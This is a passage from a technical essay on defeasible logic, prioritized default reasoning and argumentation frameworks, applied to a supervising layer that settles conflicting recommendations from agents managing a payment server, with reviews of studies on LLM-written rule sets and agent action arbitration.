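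The company could treat its alerts the same way. One rule might close an alert once the layer concludes "do not isolate," while a lower-ranked default keeps it open. If the closing rule requires that conclusion to hold under propagation, the alert stays open until the dispute about the sensor is resolved.

Maher points out that neither version accepts a conclusion just because both sides of an unresolved conflict lead to it. If the company had not ranked r1 against r2, the layer would not call an engineer, even with the rules "if you isolate, call an engineer" and "if you do not isolate, call an engineer." A simple remedy is to add a rule that calls an engineer after any alert.

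### Team defeat

The fourth step of the procedure allows a different rule to defeat each opposing rule, which logicians call team defeat. Antoniou and colleagues illustrate this with the platypus. It is a monotreme and has fur, which are reasons to class it as a mammal, but it also lays eggs and has a bill, which are reasons not to. The monotreme rule outranks the egg rule, and the fur rule outranks the bill rule. Neither rule outranks both opposing rules, but together they defeat both, so it follows that the platypus is a mammal.

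On the payment server, the diagnostics agent might object to the sensor because of the fault report and because its calibration is overdue. The repair record outranks the first objection, and a new calibration certificate outranks the second, so with team defeat the layer concludes that the sensor is reliable. *A flexible framework for defeasible logics* notes that most argumentation frameworks lack team defeat. If the company has not ranked the other pairs, the overdue calibration still counts against the repair record, and the fault report still counts against the certificate. The grounded extension would therefore leave the sensor's reliability undecided, even though someone has dealt with both problems.

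Team defeat compares the priorities of rules rather than counting the agents that support them. Ten agents that each repeat r0 cannot overcome r3, because r3 ranks above every copy of r0.

Under ambiguity blocking, requiring a single rule to beat all its opponents can produce firm verdicts of its own, so it is not necessarily more cautious. With this requirement, the layer would fail to prove that the sensor is reliable, discard r1 and conclude "do not isolate." Maher shows that logics with and without team defeat can simulate each other, but the two treatments of ambiguity cannot. The treatment of ambiguity is therefore harder to change after a company has chosen its software.

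### Rule sets written by language models

Early users of defeasible logic applied it to regulations, business rules and contracts. More recently, *Traffic Rule Formalization for Autonomous Vehicle* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) encoded Queensland's overtaking rule so that a self-driving car could reason about its exceptions. It used defeasible deontic logic, an extension that distinguishes obligations, permissions and prohibitions. The main obstacle to wider use is the labor of writing the rules. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) gives anecdotal figures that an experienced coder manages only four or five pages of law a day.

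Horner and colleagues tested whether language models could do this work. They gave eight models, including GPT-4o and o3, short passages on complaint handling from an Australian telecommunications code, and compared the output with 52 rules written by experts. With a detailed prompt and three examples, GPT-4o wrote 47 rules. Of these, 42 had the same conclusion as an expert's rule, and 32 also had the same conditions. After fine-tuning on other parts of the code, it wrote 45 rules, 36 of which fully matched an expert's. These scores are somewhat too low because the comparison counted some valid extra rules as errors.

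The test left out the superiority relation, though, which is the hardest part for a supervising layer. The models didn't write one because the passages seldom called for it. In the server example, they would have produced r0 to r4 without the three rankings that decide the outcome.

The models also used different names for the same thing. The experts wrote "resolvable15Days" throughout, but most models switched between variants such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days." This is a serious problem because defeasible logic detects a conflict only between a statement and its exact negation. If r1 concludes "isolate" and r2 concludes "keep connected," the logic detects no conflict, and the layer issues both orders. Showing the models a list of earlier names increased reuse, but they often applied the names in the wrong places.

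Human coders have the same difficulty. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same copyright provisions, and only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. Once they settled on a common vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. A company should therefore settle the list of terms before any model or person writes a rule. Because coders still disagree even with a shared vocabulary, a score against one expert's rules is only a rough measure of correctness.

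Some systems do ask the model for priorities. *LOGicalThought* (2025) has a language model label its rules and declare which override which, so that "penguins do not eat worms" overrides "birds eat worms". A model can often infer such a priority from the text, because penguins are a special case of birds. It has no similar basis for ranking r1 above r2, because that is a decision about what the company values.

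Having a model analyse a rule before translating it can improve the translation. In a paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language* (NLL2FR 2025), Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues had a model identify who must do what and describe the traffic scene implicit in the rule before writing the logic. It translated 15 of 20 traffic rules correctly, compared with 12 when it worked straight from the text. The test was small, and the target was the programming language Prolog rather than defeasible logic.

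A common mistake in the simpler task of classifying rules is to confuse "may" with "must." *PolicyKG* (2026) used Mistral 7B, a small model, to sort 443 institutional rules into types such as obligations and permissions. The model was right 86.9% of the time but labelled 22 of 75 permissions as obligations. A basic statistical classifier trained on the same collection was right 90.3% of the time. Horner and colleagues found no such errors in their final results, so the weakness may be specific to the model or the texts. In a supervising layer, the same mistake would turn permission to isolate a server into an order to do so.

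Automated review misses other errors. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent drafted scenarios, facts and rules with exceptions, and four others scored the drafts. Of the 400 drafts that passed, human annotators picked 120 that seemed especially clear, and some of these were still wrong. In one, a medical provider could lawfully process employees' health data, and the drafted rules extended that exception to the employer's personnel department. The logic was valid, but the rules treated the whole health program as a single actor. A company's rules could fail in the same way if they let every agent take a sensor offline when only the diagnostics agent has permission.

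Even so, having a model write rules once may be more accurate than asking it to judge every case. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, compared the two approaches on 949 held-out legal questions. Software running rules that a language model had helped write was significantly more accurate than each of three frontier models answering directly. However, the software used a constraint solver rather than defeasible logic. The paper also comes from the company that makes the software, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

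Companies can test both the models and the rules before relying on them. *ArgGYM* (2026) generates new defeasible reasoning problems, including translation into formal rules and reasoning about preferences, and a symbolic engine checks the answers. A few cases with known answers would catch many mistakes in a company's own rules. For example, if deleting the repair record does not change the verdict from "isolate" to "do not isolate," the model has probably omitted a rule, a priority or a shared name.

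## Prioritized default reasoning

Unlike defeasible logic, which gives at most one answer to each question, the older default logic can return several complete sets of conclusions. The supervising layer then has to use a priority ordering to choose among them. Researchers have proposed several reasonable ways to do this, which can produce different verdicts from the same rules and ranking.

### Reiter's default rules

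Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed a logic for conclusions that a reasoner may later have to withdraw. Each default rule has three parts:

- The prerequisite is something the reasoner must already have established.
- The consistency condition is something that the reasoner's conclusions must not contradict.
- The conclusion is what the reasoner may then add.

For argument A, the prerequisite is that an intrusion alert fired, and the conclusion is to isolate the server. In the most common type of default, which Reiter called normal, the consistency condition is the same as the conclusion. A's rule then means "if an alert fired and nothing rules out isolating the server, isolate it." The company could add "the sensor works" as a second consistency condition. Establishing that the sensor is faulty would then block the rule, much as C undercuts A.

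An extension is a set of conclusions, E, that the facts and the defaults support together. The lecture slides *Reiter's logic for default reasoning* define it as the union of a series of stages, starting from the facts F:

E₀ = F

Eᵢ₊₁ = Th(Eᵢ) ∪ {g : some default has conclusion g, a prerequisite in Eᵢ, and no consistency condition that E contradicts}

Th(Eᵢ) is the set of everything that follows logically from Eᵢ. The consistency test uses the finished set E, not the current stage Eᵢ, so finding an extension requires guessing E, running the construction and checking that it produces E.

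A set of defaults can have more than one extension. Suppose the layer has only the rules behind A and B. If it guesses that the server should be isolated, B's rule is inconsistent with the guess, A's rule applies, and the construction reproduces the guess. The opposite guess is reproduced in the same way, so there are two extensions.

Other defaults have no extension, such as "unless the standby server is busy, make it busy." If the guess leaves out "busy," the rule applies and adds it. If the guess includes "busy," the rule does not apply, so nothing supports the guess. The rule resembles an argument that attacks itself. Normal defaults always have at least one extension.

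### The order puzzle

If A's rule ranks above B's, any sensible method selects the extension that isolates the server. The choice is harder when applying one default supplies the prerequisite of another. The standard test case is the order puzzle, in the version by the philosopher John Horty. It is winter, and Corporal O'Reilly has orders from three officers, listed from the lowest rank to the highest:

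1. The Captain: in winter, turn the heating on.
2. The Major: in winter, keep the window shut.
3. The Colonel: if the heating is on, open the window.

Without the ranking, there are two extensions. The heating is on in both, but the window is shut in one and open in the other. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) applies three methods to the puzzle, called Greedy, Reduction and Optimization. Reduction tests a guessed outcome, and Optimization keeps the largest set of high-ranked orders that O'Reilly can obey together.

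| Method | Heating | Window | Order that loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | On | Shut | The Colonel's |
| Guess-and-test | On | Open | The Major's |
| Obeyable-set | No order to heat | Shut | The Captain's |

Each method sacrifices a different officer's order.

### The greedy method

The greedy method repeatedly applies the highest-ranked default whose prerequisite holds and whose conclusion is new and consistent with the conclusions so far. At first, only the Captain's and the Major's orders apply. The Major outranks the Captain, so O'Reilly shuts the window first. He then turns the heating on, as the Captain ordered. The Colonel's order now applies, but O'Reilly ignores it because it contradicts the decision to shut the window.

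Brewka's *Reasoning About Priorities in Default Logic*, from the 1990s, uses an ordering of the defaults to control how an extension is generated. When the defaults are normal and the ordering is total, the method always produces exactly one extension, without guessing.

The verdict itself can also be defended if the ranking only determines which of the currently applicable orders O'Reilly should follow next. The Colonel's order did not apply when O'Reilly shut the window. However, the highest-ranking officer then loses only because his order became applicable last. Young, Modgil and Rodrigues (2017) recount in *On the Interaction between Logic and Preference in Structured Argumentation* that Prakken suggested a different interpretation of the priorities, and that Brewka changed the method to accommodate it.

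### Testing a guessed outcome

Brewka and Thomas Eiter developed the revised approach in *Preferred answer sets for extended logic programs* (1998). In the version that Liao and colleagues use, the method takes a guessed outcome and finds every rule whose prerequisite holds in it. It then drops those prerequisites and applies the rules strictly by rank. The method accepts the guess if the result matches it.

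Suppose the guess is that the heating is on and the window is open. All three orders then apply. The Colonel's comes first and requires the window to be open. The Major's contradicts it and is rejected, and the Captain's requires the heating to be on. The result matches the guess. If the guess is instead that the heating is on and the window is shut, the same three orders apply and give the same result, which doesn't match the guess.

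Horty reaches the same verdict from a theory of reasons. In his account, a default provides a reason once its prerequisite holds, and a higher-ranked default that also applies can defeat it by supporting the opposite conclusion. He defends the verdict by supposing that O'Reilly will face a court-martial for disobeying any order unless obeying it would have meant disobeying an officer of equal or higher rank. If O'Reilly turns on the heating and opens the window, he has disobeyed only the Major, and the Colonel's order excuses him.

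In *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, Hansen (2007) accepts the rule about excuses but thinks Horty misapplies it. Obeying the Major conflicts with the Colonel's order only after O'Reilly has turned on the heating, which he did to obey the Captain, the lowest-ranking officer. Hansen concludes that the Captain's order is the one O'Reilly may disobey, because following it forces him to break a higher one.

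Hansen's example has the same structure. Your mother, whose wishes rank highest, says not to drive if you drink. Your best friend, who ranks second, asks you to drive to a party, and an acquaintance asks you to have a drink there. Under the greedy method, you drink and drive. Under guess-and-test, you drink and don't drive, which lets your friend down. Most people would drive and refuse the drink.

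A related objection seems stronger than either intuition. If the Captain, the lowest-ranking officer, had given no order, guess-and-test would keep the window shut, as the Major wants. Adding the Captain's order changes the result to opening the window. Hansen argues that if the ranking means anything, a lower-ranked order should not cancel the duty to obey a higher-ranked one.

Guess-and-test can also fail to return any outcome. In another of Hansen's examples, your doctor tells you to wear a scarf if you go out, your friends ask you to go out without one, and your aunt wants a letter. The doctor ranks highest and the aunt lowest. If you guess that you will go out, the doctor's order overrides your friends' request, which was the only reason to go out. If you guess that you will stay in, the doctor's order doesn't apply, so nothing overrides your friends' request and you should go out. Neither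 guess passes, so the method returns nothing, not even that you should write to your aunt. Brewka and Eiter also define a weaker version that always selects an outcome if the rules have one when priorities are ignored.

### Keeping the largest obeyable set

Hansen's alternative adapts a method from Brewka's *Preferred Subtheories* for ranking premises by reliability. It considers the orders from highest rank to lowest and keeps each one if it is possible to act without violating it or any order already kept. O'Reilly can obey a conditional order by ensuring that its condition never arises.

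The method first keeps the Colonel's order, then the Major's, because O'Reilly can obey both by leaving the heating off. Adding the Captain's order would require the window to be both open and shut, so the method drops it. This leaves O'Reilly with an order to keep the window shut.

This outcome is not one of the two extensions, because Reiter's logic would apply the Captain's order whenever nothing contradicts turning on the heating. Unlike methods that only choose among extensions, the obeyable-set method can reject a default because of what would follow from applying it, even when the default contradicts no conclusion.

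Looking ahead in this way can make the method too restrictive. Suppose the lowest-ranked rule is to restart a server tonight, the next is not to scan a server after a restart, and the highest is to scan the server. The two rules about scanning contradict each other only after a restart. The obeyable-set method keeps both and cancels the restart, which matches an abstract example by Liao and colleagues in which the method returns no conclusions. The greedy and guess-and-test methods restart the server and scan it. That seems better, because the ranking already settles whether to scan.

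Part of the disagreement may come from how people word conditional orders. Hansen suggests that the Colonel may have meant "never have the heating on with the window shut." With that wording, all the methods keep the window shut and the heating off. To test whether a conditional order is really a ban on a combination, he asks whether making the condition false would count as complying, and whether the order also works in reverse, so that a shut window means the heating should be off. If an order passes both tests, the company should write it as a ban, and the choice of method will matter less.

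### Brewka and Eiter's principles

Brewka and Eiter proposed two principles for any method that uses priorities. For default logic, Young and colleagues state them roughly as follows:

- **Principle I (preference).** If two extensions come from the same defaults except for one default each, the method should not select the extension that uses the lower-ranked of those two.
- **Principle II (relevance).** If the method selects an extension, adding a default whose prerequisite is not in that extension should not change this, provided that the ranking of the other defaults stays the same.

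In the order puzzle, both extensions use the Captain's order, but one adds the Major's and the other adds the Colonel's. Principle I therefore rules out the extension with the shut window. The greedy method selects that extension, so it violates Principle I, though Young and colleagues prove that it satisfies Principle II. Brewka and Eiter's own method satisfies both. *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics* (2011) reports that another approach, which ranks whole extensions by the defaults they apply, satisfies Principle I but violates Principle II.

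The obeyable-set method also violates Principle I. Suppose a lieutenant, who ranks below the Captain, orders the heating off in winter. The method still drops the Captain's order but keeps the lieutenant's, so the window is shut and the heating is off. An extension with the window shut and the heating on differs only in using the Captain's order instead of the lieutenant's, so choosing the lieutenant's order violates Principle I. But the method drops the Captain's order because it would cause a conflict between the Colonel's and the Major's orders, not because the lieutenant opposes it, so Hansen could reasonably reply that the principle is wrong here.

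Young and colleagues show that the greedy method can satisfy Principle I if one first re-ranks the rules in the order they become applicable. In the order puzzle, the Major then ranks first, the Captain second and the Colonel last. The verdict stays the same, so anyone who thinks the Colonel should have prevailed would still be dissatisfied. The re-ranking mainly makes explicit which ranking the greedy method was already following.

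*A Family of Descriptive Approaches To Preferred Answer Sets* (2014) adds a third principle, that a method should select some outcome whenever the rules have one without priorities. *Warranted Derivations of Preferred Answer Sets* (Šefránek and Šimko, 2011) notes that, for logic programs, which are not limited to normal defaults, this principle is incompatible with Brewka and Eiter's second. A supervising layer that always needs an answer may therefore have to accept that an apparently irrelevant rule can sometimes change that answer.

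### How the methods match weakest link and last link

Liao and colleagues prove that each method corresponds to a way of ranking arguments, if the rules are fully ranked without ties. They treat each chain of orders as an argument. The argument for opening the window has two steps, from winter to heating and from heating to the open window, while the argument for shutting it has one. These two arguments attack each other, and nothing attacks the argument for heating.

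Under the weakest-link principle, which judges an argument by its lowest-ranked rule, the argument for opening the window has the Captain's rank and loses to the argument for shutting it, which has the Major's rank. So the heating is on and the window is shut, as in the greedy method. Under the last-link principle, which compares only the final rules, the Colonel's order beats the Major's, so the heating is on and the window is open, as in guess-and-test. The obeyable-set method matches weakest link with some additional defeats. Here, the argument for shutting the window also defeats the argument for heating, because heating is the weakest step of the argument that lost.

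These results use stable extensions, so guess-and-test may return no outcome when no stable extension exists. It may also return several, even with a complete ranking. An abstract example by Liao and colleagues translates into four rules for a server, again from lowest to highest:

1. After an alert, isolate the server.
2. After an alert, do not isolate it.
3. If the server is isolated, start a forensic copy of its disk.
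4. If a forensic copy is running, keep the server isolated.

One acceptable outcome is not to isolate the server, because the second rule outranks the first. Another is to isolate it, which triggers the copy. The copy in turn justifies the isolation, because the fourth rule then supports isolation at the highest rank. The greedy and obeyable-set methods both leave the server connected.

For the weakest-link match to hold, Liao and colleagues must adjust the comparison slightly by ignoring any rules that two arguments share. Otherwise, arguments with the same weak first step would tie even if their later rules had different ranks.

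The match can also fail when rules tie. Suppose an alert triggers two rules of equal rank, one to start a scan and one to start a backup. Two higher rules, also of equal rank, forbid a backup during a scan and a scan during a backup. The greedy method starts only one of the two tasks. Weakest link also allows both to run together, which breaks both higher rules. *Prioritised Default Logic as Argumentation with Partial Order Default Priorities* (Young, Modgil and Rodrigues, 2016) extends the match to partial orderings for Brewka's greedy method by ranking arguments in a way that accounts for their structure.

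Brewka and Eiter handle a partial ordering by considering every complete ranking compatible with it. According to *A Framework for Compiling Preferences in Logic Programs*, they accept an outcome if at least one of those rankings selects it. A company that leaves many pairs of rules unranked should therefore expect several acceptable outcomes.

### Choosing a method for agents' recommendations

The order puzzle can easily arise on the payment server. Suppose an alert fires at peak hour and the company has ranked three rules, again from lowest to highest:

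1. From the diagnostics agent: after an alert, run a deep scan.
2. From the operations agent: at peak hour, keep the server in service.
3. From the security agent: during a deep scan, isolate the server.

The greedy method scans the server while it is still taking payments, guess-and-test scans and isolates it, and the obeyable-set method keeps it in service without a scan. The rules and their ranks alone do not determine which of these happens, so a specification must also name the method.

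For recommendations awaiting approval, the obeyable-set method is usually the best choice. The layer can still refuse the scan, and refusing a low-ranked action is better than breaking a high-ranked rule. However, the method's output doesn't forbid the scan; it only omits the order to run it. If the diagnostics agent can start scans without permission, the layer has to reject its recommendation explicitly. The designers should also look for cases like the cancelled restart, where two high-ranked rules block a useful action even though the ranking settles the conflict between them.

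Guess-and-test suits standing duties that auditors check one at a time, where an agent may ignore a rule only if an applicable higher-ranked rule contradicts it, as in Horty's court-martial example. But it can let a low-ranked agent use a high-ranked rule to override a rule ranked between them. Hansen describes a factory where a sign from the director says to press a red button if a light flashes, and the foreman tells a trainee never to press it. A colleague then suggests making the light flash, which would trigger the director's rule and override the foreman's. Similarly, the diagnostics agent could get the payment server taken offline against the wishes of operations just by recommending a scan.

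The greedy method is reasonable for routine work, such as scheduling backups and clearing old logs, where rank means urgency and skipping a later task does little harm. It is a poor choice for conditional safety rules, which often apply only after other decisions have been made. By then, a lower-ranked decision may have ruled out the safe action.

If the scan is already running, all three methods isolate the server. Their results differ only while the layer can still decide whether to start the scan. The layer should therefore check which actions have already begun before applying any of the methods.

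Hansen applies the puzzle to a dispute about facts, in which you trust physics most, then a coroner, then a neighbor. According to physics, lightning does not strike people in cars. The coroner reports that a man was struck by lightning, and the neighbor claims that he was driving. The sensible response is to doubt the neighbor. Under weakest link, you instead accept both the coroner's report and the neighbor's claim, and set aside the physics. Under last link, you reject the coroner's report on the basis of the neighbor's claim. Prakken's suggestion to use weakest link for facts therefore works here only if the layer also withdraws the weakest step of the losing argument, as the obeyable-set method does.

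A designer can find out which method a system uses by testing it on the order puzzle. Running the company's real rules under more than one method may also help. Brewka, Delgrande, Romero and colleagues built asprin, a tool for this kind of work in which programmers can implement different ways of handling preferences. If the methods disagree on a conflict, the company can decide in advance which outcome it wants and reword the rules or change the ranking to produce it.

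## Checking that verdicts are consistent

Even with a priority ordering and a method, the layer can reach a verdict that the company cannot carry out. Suppose a standby machine has 100 units of memory, and three agents each request 40 units, one for backups, one for reports and one for tests. Any two requests fit because they need only 80 units. A layer that checks only pairs of requests for conflicts therefore finds none, and its graph contains three arguments and no attacks. The grounded and preferred extensions both contain all three requests, which together need 120 units.

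A verdict is sound if the company can carry out all the accepted recommendations together and the layer also accepts whatever follows from them under the strict rules. The agents' premises do not have to be true. When the operations agent hides D, the layer accepts B and C, which are compatible, but the verdict is based on a fault that engineers have already repaired. Similarly, a consistency check reveals a mistake in extracting the attacks only if the mistake leads to incompatible orders.

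### Conflicts among three or more recommendations

One repair is to let several arguments attack together, an idea Nielsen and Parsons published in 2006. The requests for backups and reports then jointly attack the request for tests, and each of the other two pairs attacks the remaining request. *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (2020) calls such a framework strongly symmetric, because any attacker can swap places with the target. The grounded extension is empty, and each of the three preferred extensions contains two requests. *Inconsistent Databases and Argumentation Frameworks with Collective Attacks* (2026) applies the same idea to databases, where several entries can together violate a constraint.

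Another repair keeps ordinary attacks but states the limit as strict rules, such as "if backups and reports each get 40 units, tests do not." Software can then combine any two requests into an argument against the third. Caminada's *Rationality Postulates* gives an example with the same structure, in which John, Mary and Suzy all want to ride a two-seat tandem. There are again three preferred extensions, each with two riders, and the grounded extension leaves open who rides.

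This repair fails if each request can attack the argument against it. Each rider's argument then defends itself, which creates a fourth preferred extension with all three people on the tandem. *Identifying the Class of Maxi-Consistent Operators in Argumentation* (Vesic, 2014) gives a more general result for arguments built with classical logic from a set of contradictory statements. The attack relation cannot be symmetric if the extensions are to correspond exactly to the largest consistent subsets of those statements.

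Vesic also mentions the objection that argumentation is unnecessary in such cases because one could compute the consistent subsets directly. This seems right for a simple memory limit, where the layer can list the combinations that fit and let the priority ordering choose one. Argumentation becomes useful when the agents also dispute the reasons for the requests. Under either approach, giving each agent 33 units would be an option only if the agents also submitted smaller requests.

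### The rationality postulates

Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, proposed three postulates for any system that has both strict and defeasible rules:

- **Closure:** if the system accepts all the premises of a strict rule, it also accepts the conclusion.
- **Direct consistency:** the system never accepts both a statement and its negation.
- **Indirect consistency:** applying the strict rules to the accepted conclusions never produces a contradiction.

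The postulates apply to each extension and to the conclusions that all extensions share. A system that satisfies closure and direct consistency also satisfies indirect consistency.

In their main counterexample, John wears what looks like a wedding ring, so he is probably married, but he often stays out late with his friends, so he is probably a bachelor. Two strict rules say that a married man has a wife and a bachelor does not. The arguments that he has a wife and that he has none attack each other, but nothing attacks the arguments that he is married and that he is a bachelor. The grounded extension therefore contains both unattacked arguments and leaves open whether he has a wife. No statement in it directly contradicts another, but applying the strict rules to its conclusions produces a contradiction.

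The problem is that the strict rules work in only one direction. Caminada and Amgoud add each rule's transpositions, which swap the negated conclusion with one of the negated premises:

φ₁, …, φₙ → ψ yields φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁, ¬ψ, φᵢ₊₁, …, φₙ → ¬φᵢ

Transposing "a married man has a wife" adds the rule "a man without a wife is not married." The argument that John is a bachelor now leads to an argument that he is not married, and the argument that he is married leads to one that he is not a bachelor, so the grounded extension accepts neither. A rule has at most one transposition per premise, so software can add them with little computation. For preferred extensions, Caminada and Amgoud also require restricted rebuttal, under which an argument can rebut only the conclusion of a defeasible rule.

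Transpositions also prevent arbitrary verdicts on the payment server. Suppose A's conclusion is "isolate the server," B's is "keep taking payments," and the only strict rule is "an isolated server cannot take payments." Under restricted rebuttal, A extended by this rule attacks B, but nothing built from B attacks A. The layer would isolate the server even though nobody had ranked security above service, just because someone wrote the rule in that direction. Adding the transposition, "a server that takes payments is not isolated," restores the tie by letting B, extended by the new rule, attack A.

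Earlier systems widened the definition of a conflict to try to solve the problem. Prakken and Sartor's system extends two arguments with strict rules before checking whether they contradict each other. This works for the example about John, but fails when a strict rule has to combine the conclusions of two arguments to contradict a third. García and Simari's system handles that case, but Caminada and Amgoud found a larger one it misses, in which four conclusions together contradict a fact.

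### When ASPIC+ satisfies the postulates

Modgil and Prakken prove that ASPIC+ with priorities satisfies all three postulates, for both grounded and preferred extensions, under the following conditions:

- The strict rules include their transpositions.
- The certain premises and the strict rules do not lead to a contradiction on their own.
- No attack targets a certain premise or the conclusion of a strict rule.
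- The ordering of the arguments is "reasonable."

A reasonable ordering ranks arguments with no disputable parts above all others, and adding strict steps to an argument does not change its rank. There must also be no group of arguments in which each member outranks the argument built from the others. In the memory example, an ordering that broke this last condition would place each request above the argument against it, so all three counterarguments would fail and the layer would grant 120 units.

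A designer could easily make this mistake by multiplying confidence scores. If each request has a score of 0.9, an argument built from two of them has a score of 0.81 and loses to the third. The weakest-link and last-link principles avoid this. Suppose backups rank first, reports second and tests last. Under the elitist version of weakest link, the argument from backups and reports takes the rank of reports, so it defeats the request for tests. The other two counterarguments fail because they rely on the request for tests. The layer therefore grants backups and reports.

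Small details of the ordering can affect whether verdicts are consistent. In *Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic*, Young, Modgil and Rodrigues (2015) found an error in the original proof that the elitist comparison is reasonable. The corrected comparison ranks one set below another only if the first contains a rule strictly weaker than every rule in the second. The proofs cover weakest link and last link separately, but not a layer that uses one for facts and the other for policy.

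Under these conditions, deleting failed attacks no longer leads the layer to accept two arguments that attack each other. If an argument is too weak for its attack to succeed, the rules always supply a counterargument that defeats it. This again holds only if the graph contains every argument the rules allow.

Restricted rebuttal can be awkward in a discussion. In an example Caminada discusses, John says that Bob will attend two conferences, and Mary replies that Bob's budget covers only one trip. She cannot attack "Bob will attend both," because it follows strictly from two separate predictions. She has to argue that he will miss a particular conference, although she doesn't know which. This matters less for a supervising layer, where software can generate an argument against each prediction. If the system allows Mary's direct reply, Caminada reports that the postulates hold only for the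 grounded extension, and only if the rules are either completely ranked or not ranked at all.

### Defeasible logic and prioritized defaults

Defeasible logic doesn't satisfy indirect consistency. Caminada and Amgoud show that the version derived from Nute's work also concludes that John is both married and a bachelor. The rules for the payment server avoided this problem because r1 and r2 have exactly opposite conclusions. For the memory requests, the outcome can depend on how someone writes the limit. If the only strict rule is "backups and reports together exclude tests," and the company has set no priorities, the layer accepts backups and reports and leaves tests undecided.

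Reiter's default logic does better, because an extension contains everything that follows logically from its members. An extension of normal defaults is consistent whenever the facts are. A normal default applies only if its conclusion is consistent with the extension, so no default could contribute to an inconsistent extension, and the inconsistency would have to come from the facts. If the company states the memory limit as a fact, each extension grants two requests, and Brewka's greedy method selects the two highest-ranked ones.

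This guarantee may not hold after a translation into arguments. *On Elitist Lifting and Consistency in Structured Argumentation* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Broersen, 2018) shows that orderings that ignore shared rules, like Liao and colleagues' version of weakest link, can produce inconsistent conclusions. Re-ranking the rules to reflect the structure of the arguments, as Young and colleagues do, introduces no new inconsistencies.

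### Unrelated disputes

Non-interference requires that a dispute about one matter not change the verdict on an unrelated one. More precisely, if two sets of rules and premises share no terms, merging them should not change the conclusions that either supports. Crash resistance is a weaker requirement, under which no set of rules may make every unrelated set irrelevant when the two are merged. Stable semantics violates it because an odd cycle of attacks can leave the merged set with no stable extension.

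The danger usually comes from using all of classical logic as strict rules, since in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. In Caminada's example, John says a cup of coffee contains sugar, Mary says it doesn't, and a weather forecaster predicts rain. Software can combine John's and Mary's statements into an argument that it will not rain. This argument attacks the forecast, so the grounded extension no longer includes the argument for rain. Similarly, two agents that disagree about whether last night's backup finished could block a decision to isolate the payment server.

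Banning rules with contradictory premises does not help, because two harmless steps can lead to the same conclusion. "The coffee contains sugar" implies "the coffee contains sugar or it will not rain." Together with "the coffee contains no sugar," this implies "it will not rain." Preferred extensions solve the simple case, since each accepts only one side of the dispute about sugar. But if John and Mary each add that they themselves are unreliable, the preferred extension does not accept the forecast either.

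Wu and Podlaszewski delete every argument that contains a contradiction. This satisfies all the postulates when the rules are unranked, but they found a counterexample with last-link priorities. In *Two Aspects of Relevance in Structured Argumentation*, Grooters and Prakken instead do not allow one strict rule to be applied directly after another. Caminada notes that they prove weaker properties than the postulates. In *A Fully Rational Argumentation System for Preordered Defeasible Rules*, Heyninck and Straßer (2019) satisfy the three postulates and non-interference with partial rankings, but only for the grounded extension and without undercuts.

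*Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (Cramer and Friese, 2026) presents a more recent system that allows undercuts. Under a version of the preferred method, it satisfies the three postulates as well as non-interference and crash resistance. The system records which arguments jointly support each strict conclusion. If an attack eliminates the conclusion and the layer accepts all but one of the supporting arguments, the layer rejects the remaining one, provided that none of the others is weaker. The system requires a complete ranking of the arguments.

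Most companies can avoid the problem more simply by writing a short list of strict rules about their own equipment, and their transpositions, instead of using all of classical logic. A dispute about a backup then affects the payment server only if a rule connects them.

### Order independence

The verdict should also not depend on the order in which the layer reads the recommendations. Once the graph is complete, the grounded extension is the same for any reading order. A layer that acts on each recommendation as it arrives would instead grant memory to whichever two agents asked first. Its verdict would be consistent, but the choice of agents would be arbitrary.

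Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, tested this in a simulated world where agents move between cells on a grid. All the agents choose their moves from the same snapshot, so several moves may be valid separately but impossible together. They compared five arbitration rules:

- Joint rejection refuses every agent that wants an oversubscribed cell.
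- Sequential settlement carries out moves one at a time, in the order received.
- Fixed ID always favors the same agents.
- Random tickets give each agent a random rank, drawn without looking at the order of arrival.
- Rotating slots change the ranking at every time step.

Chen and colleagues took eight situations with six agents each and ran all 720 input orders under all five rules, for 28,800 trials. With the ranks held fixed, every rule except sequential settlement gave the same final positions in every order. Sequential settlement gave four different outcomes when agents competed for a cell. It gave six when agents stood in a line and each wanted the place of the one ahead, because an agent can move only if the one ahead has already left.

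They then ran longer tasks, in which agents had to pass through a doorway or visit a shared hub and return. The last column of the table shows the results of a separate test on 120 random situations, where the largest possible number of moves was 495.

| Rule | Depends on input order | Reached goal, doorway | Reached goal, hub | Moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rejection | No | 31.25% | 0% | 465 |
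| Sequential | Yes | 89.58% | 100% | 451 |
| Fixed ID | No | 91.67% | 100% | 487 |
| Random tickets | No | 90.28% | 100% | 488 |
| Rotating slots | No | 88.89% | 100% | 487 |

Joint rejection is consistent and doesn't depend on order, but it is nearly useless when agents compete. A supervising layer that accepts only the grounded extension of the three memory requests has the same weakness, because it leaves 100 units idle. Priorities solve most of this problem, and the three priority rules differ too little to favor one. None of the three always found the largest possible set of moves.

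Chen and colleagues also found a real case of the memory problem in an older version of their software. That version checked each request against the snapshot separately, and it exceeded the capacity in all 72 cases where agents requested more places than were available. Joint rejection and sequential settlement both avoided this.

The agents in these tests followed scripts. In 30 recorded runs with language models, the analysed steps contained 5,379 proposals but no valid competition for a cell, so all five rules gave identical results. The study therefore shows how the arbitration rules behave, but not how often language-model agents would need them.

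### A test procedure

Proofs are not enough to guarantee that a particular system is consistent. Besides the error that Young and colleagues found, Cramer and Friese report that the proof for an earlier system overlooked strict rules without premises. The software may also differ from the theory. A company can test its own layer in four steps:

1. **Generate cases.** Write a program that creates small sets of recommendations, strict rules and rankings, including ties and unranked pairs. Some cases should have limits that only three or more recommendations exceed. With ten recommendations there are only 1,024 combinations, so the program can check them all and list those that are feasible. Every extension should satisfy the three postulates.
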